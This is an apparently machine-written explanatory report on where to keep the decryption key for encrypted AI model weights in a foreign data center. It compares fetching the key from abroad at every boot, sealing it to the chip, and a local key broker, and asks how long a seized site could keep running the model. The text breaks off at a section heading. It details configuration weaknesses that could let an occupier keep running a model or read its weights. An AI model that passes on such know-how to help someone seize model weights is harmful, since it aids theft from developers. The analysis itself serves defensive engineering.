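# Where to Keep the Key to AI Model Weights in a Foreign Data Center: Fetched at Every Boot, Sealed to the Machine, or Held by a Local Broker

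## How encrypted weights are unlocked, and what a seizure changes

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them in readable form can run the model, so developers guard them closely. A developer can still run its model in a foreign data center that someone else owns by storing the weights there encrypted and controlling which machines get the key. In this approach, called confidential computing, a server gets the key only after proving that it runs software the developer has approved, and it decrypts the weights only in memory that the processor shields from the data center's operators.

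A server loses the contents of its memory when the power goes off, so it must get the key again each time it starts. The key can come from a service the developer runs abroad, from a copy locked to the server's own chip, or from a key service in the same building. The choice mostly affects convenience while the developer and the data center are on good terms, but after a seizure it may determine whether the model in the building can still be used.

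Developers of the most advanced models have mostly avoided the question by keeping the weights on machines they control and selling access over the internet. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference design for confidential AI servers notes that this prevents customers from processing their data in their own environment. Open weights let customers keep their data where it is, but the developer has to give the model away. Encrypting the weights is an attempt to protect both the customer's data and the developer's model.

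Companies build data centers abroad for cheap energy, quick permits and faster responses to nearby users, but local law may let a government compel them to disclose data or change how they operate, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). War is another risk. The United Arab Emirates began revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus after the Iranian attacks of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

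### Developer, host and customer

The developer owns the weights. The host, which may be a company or a state, owns or operates the data center. The customer sends prompts and gets answers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, assumes that none of the three trusts the other two.

The host must still be trusted to some extent because it controls the machines' power. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* relies on the host only to keep the machines available and launch the software correctly. The host never gets readable weights, keys or decrypted memory. The *Security Model* for a confidential service from the developer Cohere sets the same limits and states that the infrastructure operator can still stop or restart the environment.

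The "host" of a foreign data center can mean the company that operates it or the government of the country where it stands. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected 775 data center projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. It found that American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value, and 56 percent of those with a reported AI use. The state where the building stands can claim jurisdiction because the building is on its territory, and the operator's home state can claim it because the company is its national. The paper notes that actual control depends on which state can enforce its claim and on whether the company cooperates. An American developer may therefore start with an American operator as its host and end up facing the local government.

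### Two keys for one file

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, makes a file of about a terabyte. The developer generates a random 256-bit (32-byte) key, called the weight key, and encrypts the file with it. The developer then encrypts the weight key with a second key, the wrapping key, and stores the wrapped weight key next to the encrypted file. This method is called envelope encryption, and the two keys are known in the literature as the data encryption key and the key encryption key.

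Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes keeping the wrapping key in a central key service, which it never leaves. To open the weight file, a machine sends the wrapped weight key to the service, which unwraps it and returns the 32-byte key. The terabyte file itself is not sent, and it would far exceed the 64 kibibytes that Google's service accepts per request.

This lets the developer leave nearly everything on the host's disks. A thief who copies the encrypted file and the wrapped key can't use them yet, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the thief can keep the copy and wait until someone compromises the key service or breaks the cipher.

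The wrapping key can stay with the developer forever, but the weight key has to reach the server in readable form, or the server cannot decrypt the weights. The developer can decide whether to hand over the weight key, but cannot take it back once it is in the server's memory and the links are down.

### Memory the host cannot read

Running a model requires arithmetic on its unencrypted weights, so they must exist in readable form somewhere in the host's building while the model runs. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data that stays encrypted, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for models of this size.

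On an ordinary server, the model runs in a virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer that shares the physical one with others. The host controls the hypervisor, the program that manages these VMs, so an administrator could copy the VM's whole memory to a disk and search it for the key to the weights. A confidential VM prevents this by encrypting its memory. The chipmaker AMD gives each such VM its own encryption key inside the processor, and a hypervisor that reads the VM's memory gets only encrypted bytes. Intel sells an equivalent called TDX. "Enclave" is the general word for any environment with this kind of hardware protection, whether it holds a whole VM or a single program.

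Large models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate chips, so the weights have to be sent to them. A GPU in confidential mode extends the protection to that transfer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The processor encrypted the weights on their way to the GPUs, and the GPUs encrypted what they sent to one another, so a probe on the cable between two chips would record ciphertext.

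Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. The protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 percent in a well-configured setup, and by 30 to 40 percent when the software was badly configured. Training lost 10 to 13 percent. They assumed the hardware was secure and measured only the slowdown. Somebody who seizes a well-tuned site therefore gains almost no speed by getting the weights out of the enclaves.

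### Measurement and attestation

Encrypted memory does not protect the weights if the host can start its own program inside a confidential VM and have that program write them to a disk. The developer therefore has to know what software is in the VM before releasing the key.

The processor computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software it loads into the enclave. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes one product in which the measurement covers the operating system kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line. If the host adds one word to that command line to open a debugging console, the hash changes completely and no longer matches the value on the developer's list.

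The amount of software the hash covers varies widely. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, distinguish four levels: the processor, its firmware, the kernel inside the VM, and everything that runs on top of the kernel. They say the most basic deployments cover mainly the processor and its firmware, and only as they were at launch. A developer protecting weights needs all four levels covered, because the program that handles the weights runs on top of the kernel.

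Attestation reports the measurement to someone who can act on it. The chip signs a statement of what software runs in the enclave and on what kind of hardware, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet engineering community's reference text on attestation, lists among its standard cases a manufacturer that releases the key to a machine-learning model after a device passes attestation, with the customer as a possible attacker.

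Pattern Labs and Anthropic and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describe much the same exchange. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. The verifier, the program that will judge the evidence, sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs a report that binds together the measurement, the nonce and the public key. The GPU supplies a report of its own.
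3. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the approved values. For this it needs collateral: the manufacturer's certificates, lists of revoked ones, and the reference values themselves.
4. If everything matches, the key service unwraps the weight key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it over.

The nonce stops the host from replaying an old report. All of this traffic crosses the host's network, so the host can copy the final message. The public key keeps the host from reading it, because only the enclave has the matching private key.

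None of these steps determines where the verifier and the key service have to be. Birkholz and colleagues say that one entity can play several roles, and that a verifier's owner can build the approval rules into the verifier in advance. Some designs split the work among more parties, as in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, where the verifier hands part of the checking to online services that NVIDIA and Intel run.

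### Three places for the key

An overseas key service is a machine under the developer's control, outside the host country. Each time a confidential VM starts, it connects to that service, passes attestation and receives the weight key. The VM keeps the key in its encrypted memory and never writes it to a disk. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic add an option for the developer to keep the service offline by default and connect it only when a server needs to decrypt.

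A sealed key is stored on the server's own disk. The VM receives the weight key once, after attestation, and encrypts it with a second key that the chip can reproduce only for approved software. At the next start, the chip reproduces the second key and the VM uses it to decrypt the stored weight key. The stored copy cannot be decrypted on another chip or under different software.

A local broker is a key service inside the facility. It does the same checks as an overseas one and releases the weight key without contacting anyone outside. NVIDIA's reference flow uses this approach. The developer loads its keys and release policy into a key management system on the customer's premises. The broker can itself run in an enclave, which is one of the arrangements Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider.

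The paper also discusses a fourth place to keep the key, the ordinary key service of the cloud company that hosts the model. This is the most convenient option, but the host has physical and network access to the service and could bypass its policies to decrypt the weights. It is left out here because the host already holds the key and would not need to seize the building to get it.

### What the occupier has

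The occupier is whoever controls the building, power, network and staff after a seizure. It may be an army, a ministry or the host itself. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* lists an attempt to seize control of the chips as one move host governments could make.

Seizing the building also gives the occupier the encrypted weight files, the wrapped key stored beside them, and the approved software image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise keeping the developer's secrets out of the image because anyone can take it apart. They also note that a good image works for many models and may seldom need changing. The occupier can start as many copies of the image as the machines can run.

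The developer responds to a seizure by cutting its links to the site and refusing to send more keys. The cut-off is the moment after which the site receives nothing more from the developer, even if the occupier caused it by pulling the cable in the first minute. It stops new keys from arriving, but it also stops revocations, software updates and orders to erase anything. The site may still be able to reach the chipmakers' online services, because it may still have internet access.

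After a seizure, nothing that attestation covers has changed. The chips and the software image are the same, so the measurement is the same as it was the day before. Because the signed report describes only hardware and software, it does not show who is in the server room.

The usual threat models fit this situation on secrecy but not on availability. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, as an occupier would. (NVIDIA's guarantees exclude attacks on the chips themselves, which are discussed later.) NVIDIA also warns that the host can power the machine off, block the network or refuse to launch the VM. A paying customer would consider these failures, but after a seizure the developer would welcome any of them, because it worries that the occupier will keep everything running.

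The closest NVIDIA's own material comes to this worry is a test in *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*. The developer disables its model key, and decryption should then fail "during boot or startup". The test assumes that the developer still controls the key service, and it doesn't cover a server that is already running.

### Two things that can go wrong

A seizure can end badly for the developer in two ways, and they call for different defenses.

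In one outcome of a seizure, the site keeps running the model inside its enclaves. The occupier sends prompts and gets answers but never sees the weights. He can use the model only through the approved software, with whatever restrictions the developer built into it, and only on hardware that can pass attestation. He cannot move the model to a different kind of machine or retrain it unless the approved software allows that. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* presents the host's ability to run the service without reading the model as a merit of the design, but after a seizure the same arrangement gives the occupier a working model.

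In the other outcome, the occupier obtains readable weights. He can then copy them, run them anywhere, train the safeguards out of them or pass them to an ally, and the developer cannot undo it. This is clearly the worse outcome, and confidential computing exists to prevent it. It requires a flaw in the approved software, a failure of the hardware or a leak of the key somewhere else.

The main question here is whether the occupier can keep running the model after a seizure. He could do so for months even if every component works as its maker intended. Whether he can depends largely on where the key is kept.

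### Five events after the cut-off

Programs at a seized site will crash, parts will fail, and the power will eventually go out. NVIDIA already plans for host reboots, VM restarts and key-service outages as part of normal operation. The test for each design is whether a confidential VM running the approved image ends up with the weight key when these events happen after the cut-off.

1. A server keeps running. Nobody touches it, and its VM has had the weight key in memory since before the cut-off.
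2. One VM restarts, after a crash or because an operator restarted it. Its memory is gone. The chip and the disk are the same as before, and the other servers are still up.
3. A server is replaced. The new machine has a different chip, which the developer may never have seen, but the occupier can move the old machine's disks into it.
4. A new server is added. The occupier wants more capacity and brings in a machine of an approved type that has no history at the site and no old disks.
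5. The whole site loses power. Every machine goes down together, including any that ran a key service, and the occupier has to bring them back from what is on the disks. This is a cold start, with no key left in any memory in the building.

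## Fetching the key from abroad at every boot

With an overseas key service, four of the five events give the occupier no working copy of the model. If he restarts a VM after the cut-off, replaces a server, adds one or brings the site back from a blackout, a VM starts with empty memory and requests the weight key from abroad, but receives no reply. If nobody touches a server, its VM still has the key it received before the cut-off and keeps answering prompts. The strength of this design therefore depends on how long such a server keeps running.

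### One boot from start to finish

When an operator switches on an eight-GPU server whose key service is abroad, the attestation exchange described earlier becomes part of the boot.

1. The host's software loads the approved image into a confidential VM, whose memory contains no secrets yet.
2. The VM contacts the key service. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it has no connection of its own to the outside, so programs that the host runs pass its messages along. The VM and the service encrypt the channel between them, which means the host can delay or drop the traffic but can't read it.
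3. The service sends a fresh nonce, and the VM answers with its CPU and GPU evidence, a one-time public key and the wrapped weight key.
4. The service checks the evidence against the developer's policy. In NVIDIA's version, it rejects the VM if the firmware or software differs from the approved versions, if somebody has switched off a security feature, if the manufacturer has revoked a certificate, or if a GPU is in an unapproved state.
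5. If the VM passes, the service returns the weight key, encrypted with the one-time public key. The VM decrypts the weight file, loads the weights into the GPUs and starts taking requests.

Since the weight file is already on site, a slow link is enough as long as it works when the machine boots.

The developer has to build and run this service itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that protecting the service's own keys and checking attestation reports correctly are hard engineering problems. A checking mistake is worse than an outage because a service that accepts a bad report gives the key to whoever sent it, even without a seizure.

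### Why old recordings don't help

The host carries all of this traffic, so an occupier may have months of recorded key releases, which he could try to use in two ways.

While the service is still up, he could send it an old attestation report that once passed, but the service would reject the report because its nonce is old.

After the cut-off, the nonce no longer matters because there is no service left to fool. The occupier would now want to replay the service's recorded answer to a newly started VM. This fails because each VM generates a one-time key pair, so the new VM cannot decrypt an answer encrypted with the old VM's public key. The matching private key existed only in the memory of the old VM, which has since stopped. Google Cloud publishes an example system that works the same way, though it protects users' prompts rather than weights. Its program generates a key pair when it starts,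 and the private key disappears when the program's container stops.

The protection depends on the private key being new every time. If the approved image saved the private key to disk, or took its random numbers from a source the host could repeat, the old recordings would become valuable.

The occupier could also set up a machine that poses as the overseas service. The machine would receive the wrapped weight key, which he already has, but couldn't unwrap it.

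### What stays in memory

After the boot, the readable weights are in the GPUs' memory, and the weight key is in the VM's encrypted memory. The VM's memory may also hold a second readable copy of the weights, left over from loading. Modern servers have room for it. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operations report on a South Korean training cluster, describes servers with 2 tebibytes of main memory and eight GPUs with 192 gigabytes each, so a terabyte of weights fits in either the main memory or the GPUs' combined memory.

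The developer can have the approved software erase the weight key and any spare copy of the weights once the GPUs are loaded. This matters only when the weights have to be loaded again, such as after the program that runs the model crashes or a GPU needs a reset. The VM must then fetch the key from abroad again, whereas a VM that had kept the key could reload the weights by itself, even after the cut-off.

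Confidential mode makes reloading more common. NVIDIA (2025) explains in an operations guide for its confidential GPUs that the GPU and its driver agree on shared keys when the driver starts, and that these keys are lost if the driver exits. The GPU then refuses a new session until a reset has wiped it. NVIDIA tells operators to switch on a setting that keeps the driver running when the GPU is idle. It also warns that if someone clears a certain status flag after attestation, the only way to recover is to reset the whole VM. Both problems are nuisances at a connected site, but an occupier who clears the flag at a seized site loses the use of a server, because the VM can't fetch its key from abroad when it restarts.

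### How long a running server lasts

No public figures exist on how long confidential VMs run when nobody is allowed to restart them. The best substitute is data from large training runs, whose operators count every interruption.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on an earlier generation of its models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training. The cluster had up to 16,384 GPUs, or 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each. If each interruption had forced one server to restart, the average time between restarts of a given server would have been

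2,048 × 54 / 419 ≈ 264 days.

If servers fail independently and at a constant rate, the share still running after *t* days is e^(−*t*/264). That gives 89 percent after 30 days, 50 percent after about six months, and 25 percent after a year.

Newer figures vary widely around this. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, or one per server every 435 days. For 100,000 GPUs it gives one failure every 18 minutes. With eight GPUs to a server, that is one per server every 156 days, so the larger cluster also had a higher rate per server. Lablup counted 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers, or one per server every 204 days. The lowest rate is IBM's 2 to 5 percent hardware failures per month, cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from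 hardware failures while serving models. If that means 2 to 5 percent of servers, each one fails about once every 600 to 1,500 days.

| Data | Days between interruptions, per server | Still running after 30 days | Still running after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | 156 | 83% | 10% |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 204 | 86% | 17% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 16,384 GPUs | 264 | 89% | 25% |
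| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | 435 | 93% | 43% |
| IBM's rate, from *ReviveMoE* | 600–1,500 | 95–98% | 54–78% |

The sources agree fairly well that the occupier still has more than four fifths of his servers after the first month, but they disagree a lot about the first year. The first month probably matters more to a developer hoping that a seized site will run down by itself, and the estimates for it are discouraging.

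Several of the assumptions behind the table are doubtful, and most of them make the occupier's position look worse than it is.

Many interruptions don't require restarting the VM. Of the 419 in Meta's older run, 54 were software bugs and 35 were faults in network switches or cables. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training jobs quickly, cites one study in which restarting the job on the same machines fixed 22.7 percent of failures at ByteDance, and another, of 256 GPUs, in which restarting the processes fixed 73 percent. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures came with a GPU error code. Lablup classified two of these as needing only a restart of the program, six as needing a GPU reset and two as needing a reboot of the whole server.

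If 73 percent of the interruptions in Meta's older run had left the VM alone, the average running time would rise from 264 days to 978, and 69 percent of the servers would still be running after a year. If the share were ByteDance's 22.7 percent, 34 percent of the servers would still be running. These higher figures apply only if the VM still has the weight key or a spare copy of the weights. If the approved software erases both after loading, a program crash makes the server unusable just as a reboot does, and the original 25 percent is the better guess. Erasing both is therefore an easy way to shorten the occupier's time, although it also means more requests to the overseas service in normal operation.

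Failures are also concentrated in a few bad machines. At Lablup's site, operators repeatedly removed faulty or slow servers from training jobs, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the removals. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. At a seized site, the bad machines would stop working early, and the rest would last longer than a constant failure rate suggests.

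An occupier who serves a few users can also put a lighter load on the machines than training does. Training keeps thousands of GPUs working in lockstep, and Meta saw its data center's power draw jump by tens of megawatts when they all started or stopped together. Meta's older run had 47 planned interruptions on top of the 419 unplanned ones, for maintenance such as firmware upgrades. An occupier who knows that a rebooted machine won't get the key again will skip that maintenance.

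The occupier would have less time if spare parts or the manufacturer's support stopped coming, or if the cooling got worse. He would also have less time with a model too big for one server, because the failure of any server it runs on can stop it. If the model needs four servers, only 63 percent of such groups would survive the first month at Meta's older rate. The occupier could combine working servers from broken groups only if the approved software can regroup VMs that already have their weights loaded.

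The largest gap in the estimate is its treatment of power cuts. The formula assumes that servers fail independently, but a power cut stops them all at once, and afterwards nothing at the site can decrypt the weights. The occupier's best plan is therefore to install generators and leave every server on. The developer can't cut the power from abroad. If it notices the seizure while the network links still work, it should order the VMs to shut down before closing the key service to them, because closing the service doesn't stop a VM that is already running.

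### Google's half-hour limit

A developer that doesn't want to wait for machines to break can have running VMs stop when they lose contact. Google Cloud does this in Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API, a product that runs its Gemini model on a customer's premises. The product has been in public preview since September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). The model runs in confidential VMs on a single server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The server needs a constant internet connection, over which the attestation service keeps up a regular signal, or heartbeat, with Google. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the VMs shut down until it returns.

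On a seized server, this would cut the occupier's time from months to half an hour. It would also stop the service for an ordinary customer whose internet connection fails for longer than that. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Survivability mode* lets ordinary programs on the same platform run for up to seven days without a connection.

Whether the limit would hold against an occupier depends on which program enforces it. Google says the VMs "are shut down", but its public documentation doesn't name the program that shuts them down. The attestation covers both the VMs and the software environment that hosts them. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google supplies and manages that software, while the customer owns the machine. This arrangement is consistent with either enforcement from outside the VMs or a timer inside them.

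A program on the host could count the minutes and then signal the hypervisor to stop the VMs. This is enough against a customer who leaves Google's software alone, but an occupier has physical access to the machine and can try to kill the program or block the signal. Altered host software would fail the next attestation, but Google receives no attestations after the cut-off.

A timer inside the VM is much harder to get at. It is part of the measured software and runs in encrypted memory, so the occupier can't edit it in place, and an image without the timer would never have received the key. He would have to deceive the timer about how much time has passed. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* has the server get the time from Google's time servers through the customer's own network, which an occupier would control. Whether that matters depends on which clock the timer uses. (The same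 problem comes up with keys that expire, discussed later.)

A heartbeat also needs strict control over key release. If a VM stopped after 30 minutes but could restart with a key stored on site, the occupier would get another half hour with every boot. A customer or developer judging such a product should ask where the timer runs and where a restarted VM gets its key. Google's public pages cover neither point for the connected version of its platform. Google also sells a fully disconnected version (Sambi, 2026), which can't depend on a heartbeat or a key from abroad.

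### Keeping the key service offline

Everything so far assumes that the developer has cut the links. Until it does, an overseas service that answers automatically will keep releasing keys to a seized site, because attestation shows the same chips and software as before. The developer will probably hear within minutes if soldiers storm the building, but it may take weeks to learn that a ministry has quietly taken over the operator. During those weeks, the ministry can restart VMs and add servers freely.

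Keeping the key service offline by default, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "controlled availability", reduces this risk. They propose it to make unexpected key requests from an attacker less likely, and say the service could be connected automatically or by hand.

If a request from the site connects the key service automatically, an occupier who seizes the site only has to send a request. When a person has to connect the service, that person can first ask why the server restarted, call someone at the site, or compare the request with the maintenance plan. The developer then has to decide to release each key, whereas an automatic service releases it unless somebody has decided to stop it.

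How practical this is depends on the size of the site. If each server restarts once every 264 days, a site with 20 servers needs a key about every 13 days, which one person can easily handle. A site with 1,000 servers needs almost four keys a day. A site with 10,000 needs 38, so the key service would be online for much of the working day, with somebody approving requests out of habit. Planned updates add more requests, and after a power cut every server requests a key at the same time. For large sites, releasing keys only during a fixed daily window might be a workable compromise, though a crashed server would sit idle until the next window.

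Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key service. At a site whose normal restart rate is known, the log can reveal a covert takeover, because an occupier who is adding servers needs more key releases than normal restarts require.

### Settings that leave a key on site

A single convenience setting can let a site restart without its overseas key service. Someone usually adds it to get through an outage.

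Google Cloud's *Security best practices* gives an example involving disk encryption rather than model weights. A customer who manages its own keys can have each machine fetch its disk key from Google's key service at every cold start. By default, a machine that reboots while the site is disconnected can't rejoin its cluster. But the customer can use one option in the command that creates the cluster to set an "offline reboot" window, which is zero by default and seven days at most, according to Google Cloud's *Class SurvivabilityConfig (0.5.18)*. Google warns that during this window machines can reboot and rejoin even if the customer has disabled or deleted the key.

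The approved image itself may write the weight key to disk. A programmer might do this on purpose to speed up restarts, but it can also happen by accident. An operating system that runs short of memory moves some of the memory's contents to a swap file, hibernation saves all of them, and a crash can produce a memory dump. If these files are unencrypted, the occupier can read the key and use it to decrypt the weights, which is far worse than the site continuing to run. If the machine encrypts the files with a key that it can recover by itself, the developer has a sealed key without having chosen one. The developer can prevent all of this by configuring the image, if the measurement covers the relevant settings.

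The key that encrypts a confidential VM's memory is temporary, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out, so a plain snapshot of that memory is useless once the VM has stopped. Live migration is more dangerous because it moves a running VM to another machine with the weight key still in memory, so the VM needs no new release from abroad. If migration works with the GPUs in use, an occupier could move VMs off a failing server before it stops working, and the failure rates above would no longer limit him. Google and Intel have also found vulnerabilities in Intel's version of live migration, according to a Google engineer quoted in Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. On both AMD and Intel processors, the signed report shows whether a VM permits migration, so the key service can refuse any VM that does.

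The most obvious mistake, and perhaps the most tempting, is to put a fallback key server on site. After the first long outage, the operations team will want a second key service, and the same building is the convenient place for it. But that server is in effect a local broker, and it is dangerous because it can unwrap the weight key itself. A simple cache of the overseas service's answers would do no harm, since each answer works for only one VM.

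The main key service may also be closer to the data center than the developer thinks. Google requires customers who manage their own disk keys on its platform to create those keys in the same cloud region as the installation. If that region is in the host country, a government that seizes the data center can also target the key service.

Finally, servers can copy the weights from each other. Salpekar and colleagues sped up recovery by letting restarted GPUs copy the model's current state from GPUs that were still running. Their system is for training, but a service that answers prompts could save loading time in the same way. A restarted VM would get decrypted weights from another server and never need the weight key. As long as one server at the seized site kept running, the occupier could restart or replace the others and add new ones, so only a blackout of the whole site would stop him.

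## Sealing the key to the machine

A server with a sealed key has to contact the developer only once, to receive the key. After that, an occupier who seizes the site can restart the server without any connection as often as they like, even after a blackout of the whole site. The sealed key does not work on a processor that never received it, so the occupier cannot replace failed processors with new ones. But the site loses capacity only as its hardware wears out, which probably takes years.

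### A key the chip can compute again

Nobody stores the second key, the one that encrypts the weight key on the server's disk. The processor computes this sealing key again whenever the approved software asks for it:

sealing key = KDF(chip secret, software identity, version numbers)

A key derivation function (KDF) always gives the same output for the same inputs, and changing one bit of any input produces an unrelated key. Nobody can work backward from the output to the chip secret.

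Every processor has a different chip secret. Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*, describe AMD's version as a secret fused into the die. Software can request keys derived from it but can't read the secret itself.

The software identity is usually the measurement. The processor or its firmware supplies it, so a program can't supply a false one. Some chips can instead use the identity of whoever signed the software.

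The version numbers go up when a manufacturer or developer fixes a security flaw. Software can generally get a key for its current version or an older one, but not a newer one. If a VM seals its key under firmware version 7, the same machine can still open the file after an update to version 8, but an occupier who reinstalls the flawed version 6 can't open it.

### From the first release to a blackout

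Suppose an eight-GPU server starts for the first time while the developer and the host are on good terms, and the occupier seizes the site 200 days later.

1. On the first day, the VM passes attestation and receives the weight key from the developer's service abroad.
2. The VM asks the processor for a sealing key. The processor computes it from its own secret, the VM's measurement and the current version numbers.
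3. The VM encrypts the weight key with the sealing key and writes the result to the host's disk. With AES-GCM, a common cipher, the file takes 60 bytes: 32 for the encrypted key, 12 for a random starting value and 16 for a tag that reveals tampering. The VM then erases the sealing key from its memory.
4. On day 200, the occupier takes the building and the developer cuts the links. A month later the power fails, and every VM loses its memory.
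5. When the power returns, the occupier loads the same image on the same server. The processor computes the same sealing key as on the first day. The VM decrypts the 60-byte file, uses the weight key to decrypt the weights, and starts answering prompts.

The last step sends no message out of the building. If the occupier had changed the image, the measurement and therefore the sealing key would have been different, and the tag would not have matched. The tag would also not have matched if he had moved the disk to a server with another processor.

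Nobody verifies the VM's attestation in that last step either. An overseas service can refuse a machine because the manufacturer has revoked its certificate or because researchers have found a hole in the image. A sealed file stays usable whatever anyone learns later. Even if the developer patched the image on day 100, the occupier may still have the old image and the old sealed file, and the two still work together. (Restoring old files in this way is called rollback, and stopping it takes extra machinery.)

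The GPUs need a separate check because the sealing key comes from the main processor alone. In the overseas design, the key service checks the GPUs' evidence before it releases the key. A VM that opens a sealed file has to make that check itself. If the approved image skips it, the occupier could attach a GPU that isn't in confidential mode and have the VM send it readable weights.

### The exact program or its signer

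A developer who ties the sealing key to the measurement has to release the weight key again after every software update, because the new image has a new hash and can't open the old file. Tying the sealing key to the signer instead lets any image the developer signs open the file, provided its version number is high enough.

Islet's *Sealing Key Derivation*, a design document for confidential VMs on Arm processors, describes sealing keys that depend on the signing authority and survive software and firmware updates as long as the same developers supply the updates. A developer can also include the VM's initial measurement in the derivation, but the key then changes whenever an update changes that measurement.

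For model weights, sealing the key to the program's measurement is safer than sealing it to the developer's signature. With a signer-based key, any image the developer has ever signed could give an attacker access. An old test build that prints debugging information might be enough, if a copy is on the site's disks and nobody has raised the version number since. The developer's signing key also becomes about as valuable as the weight key, because whoever steals it can sign a program that opens the sealed file and prints its contents.

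The extra key releases are a small burden while the links are up. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, explain that sealing to one processor and one program makes updates hard, because the owner has to export the enclave's data in readable form and load it into the new version. But a developer of model weights still has the original key at home and can send it again to the new image after a normal attestation. Unlike crashes, updates can also wait until the connection works.

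Wilde and colleagues built a toolkit that lets an enclave pass its data to a new version or to another device. Moving up to 16 kilobytes took at most 0.7 seconds, and a weight key is far smaller. Their design lets only trusted parties start a move. A developer using something like it would have to make sure the host isn't one of those parties, or the occupier could enroll new servers by himself.

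### What the hardware offers

**Intel SGX** protects a single program rather than a whole VM. It offers both kinds of sealing key, one tied to the exact program and one tied to its signer. A program can request the key for an earlier firmware version, so it can still decrypt its files after a firmware update. SGX can't protect a large model running on GPUs, but a small SGX program can hold a key for a VM on the same processor.

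**AMD SEV-SNP** gives the sealing key directly to the confidential VM. Linux documentation reproduced on Patchew describes a request that derives a key from a root key. The VM can use the derived key for any purpose, including sealing. The VM can select either the chip's root key or one supplied by a migration agent, a helper VM that manages moves between machines. The migration agent's root key can follow the VM to another server, so a developer who wants the sealing key to stay on one machine has to choose the chip's root key.

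The VM also chooses which values AMD's firmware mixes into the key: the launch measurement, the VM's security policy, two labels for the image and its product family, and version numbers for the image and the firmware. The signer's identity isn't an option. Leaving out the measurement makes updates easier, but it's a bad idea here because the host may then be able to start its own image with the same labels and derive the same key. The chip's root key also depends on the firmware level, so a developer should test whether a sealed file still opens after a firmware update before relying on sealing.

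Sealing is least settled on **Intel TDX**. *Loose SEAL*, a post on the Flashbots forum, calls sealing "notably absent in TDX" and suggests that Intel may have left it out because sealed data is vulnerable to replay attacks. *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)*, part of the documentation for the confidential computing network Cocoon, states that TDX 1.5 has no sealing key of its own and that TDX 2.0 is expected to have one.

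Intel has since specified an optional function that gives a confidential VM a persistent key, which depends on the platform, the VM's measurements and configuration, and version numbers (Intel, 2025). Under a draft interface specification (Intel, 2026), the VM can tie the key to its initial measurement, its later boot measurements, its signer or its owner's configuration, and it can add 32 bytes of its own random data.

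A particular server may not have this function. The draft specification includes a flag that is on only if both the installed TDX software module and the processor platform support sealing, so a buyer should have someone read the flag on the actual machine.

The host's hypervisor also has to enable sealing for each VM, and Intel leaves that setting out of the signed report. A developer who doesn't want sealing therefore can't confirm from an attestation report that it is off. The developer has to leave the sealing code out of the approved image, which the measurement covers.

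**TPM 2.0** is a standard for the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip usually found on the motherboard. The TPM encrypts a secret with its own key and decrypts it only if the machine's boot measurements match the ones the owner chose. A firmware update changes some of those measurements, so the owner has to seal the secret again or use a policy that accepts signed updates.

A physical TPM is poorly suited to protecting model weights because it measures how the host's server booted and releases the key to the host's software. This works for a company protecting its own servers from thieves, but the developer of the weights doesn't trust the host's software.

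**AWS Nitro Enclaves**, Amazon's isolated environments, have no persistent storage and no sealing key. An enclave can store an encrypted file on the ordinary VM next to it, but after a restart it needs a key from elsewhere to read the file. Programs in the enclave normally fetch that key from Amazon's key service after attestation, so in a seizure this setup works like one that fetches the key at every boot.

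| Hardware and choice | Old sealed file after a software update | After a firmware update |
|---|---|---|
| SGX, exact program | New program can't open it | Opens |
| SGX, signer | Opens | Opens |
| SEV-SNP with measurement | New image can't open it | Needs testing |
| TDX with measurement, where available | New image can't open it | Opens if the VM asks for the old version's key |
| TDX with signer, where available | Opens | Opens if the VM asks for the old version's key |
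| TPM 2.0 | Depends on the chosen measurements | Usually needs resealing |
| Nitro Enclaves | No sealing key | No sealing key |

These differences matter mostly before a seizure, because the occupier doesn't need updates and can leave the image and firmware unchanged.

### Cocoon's workaround for TDX
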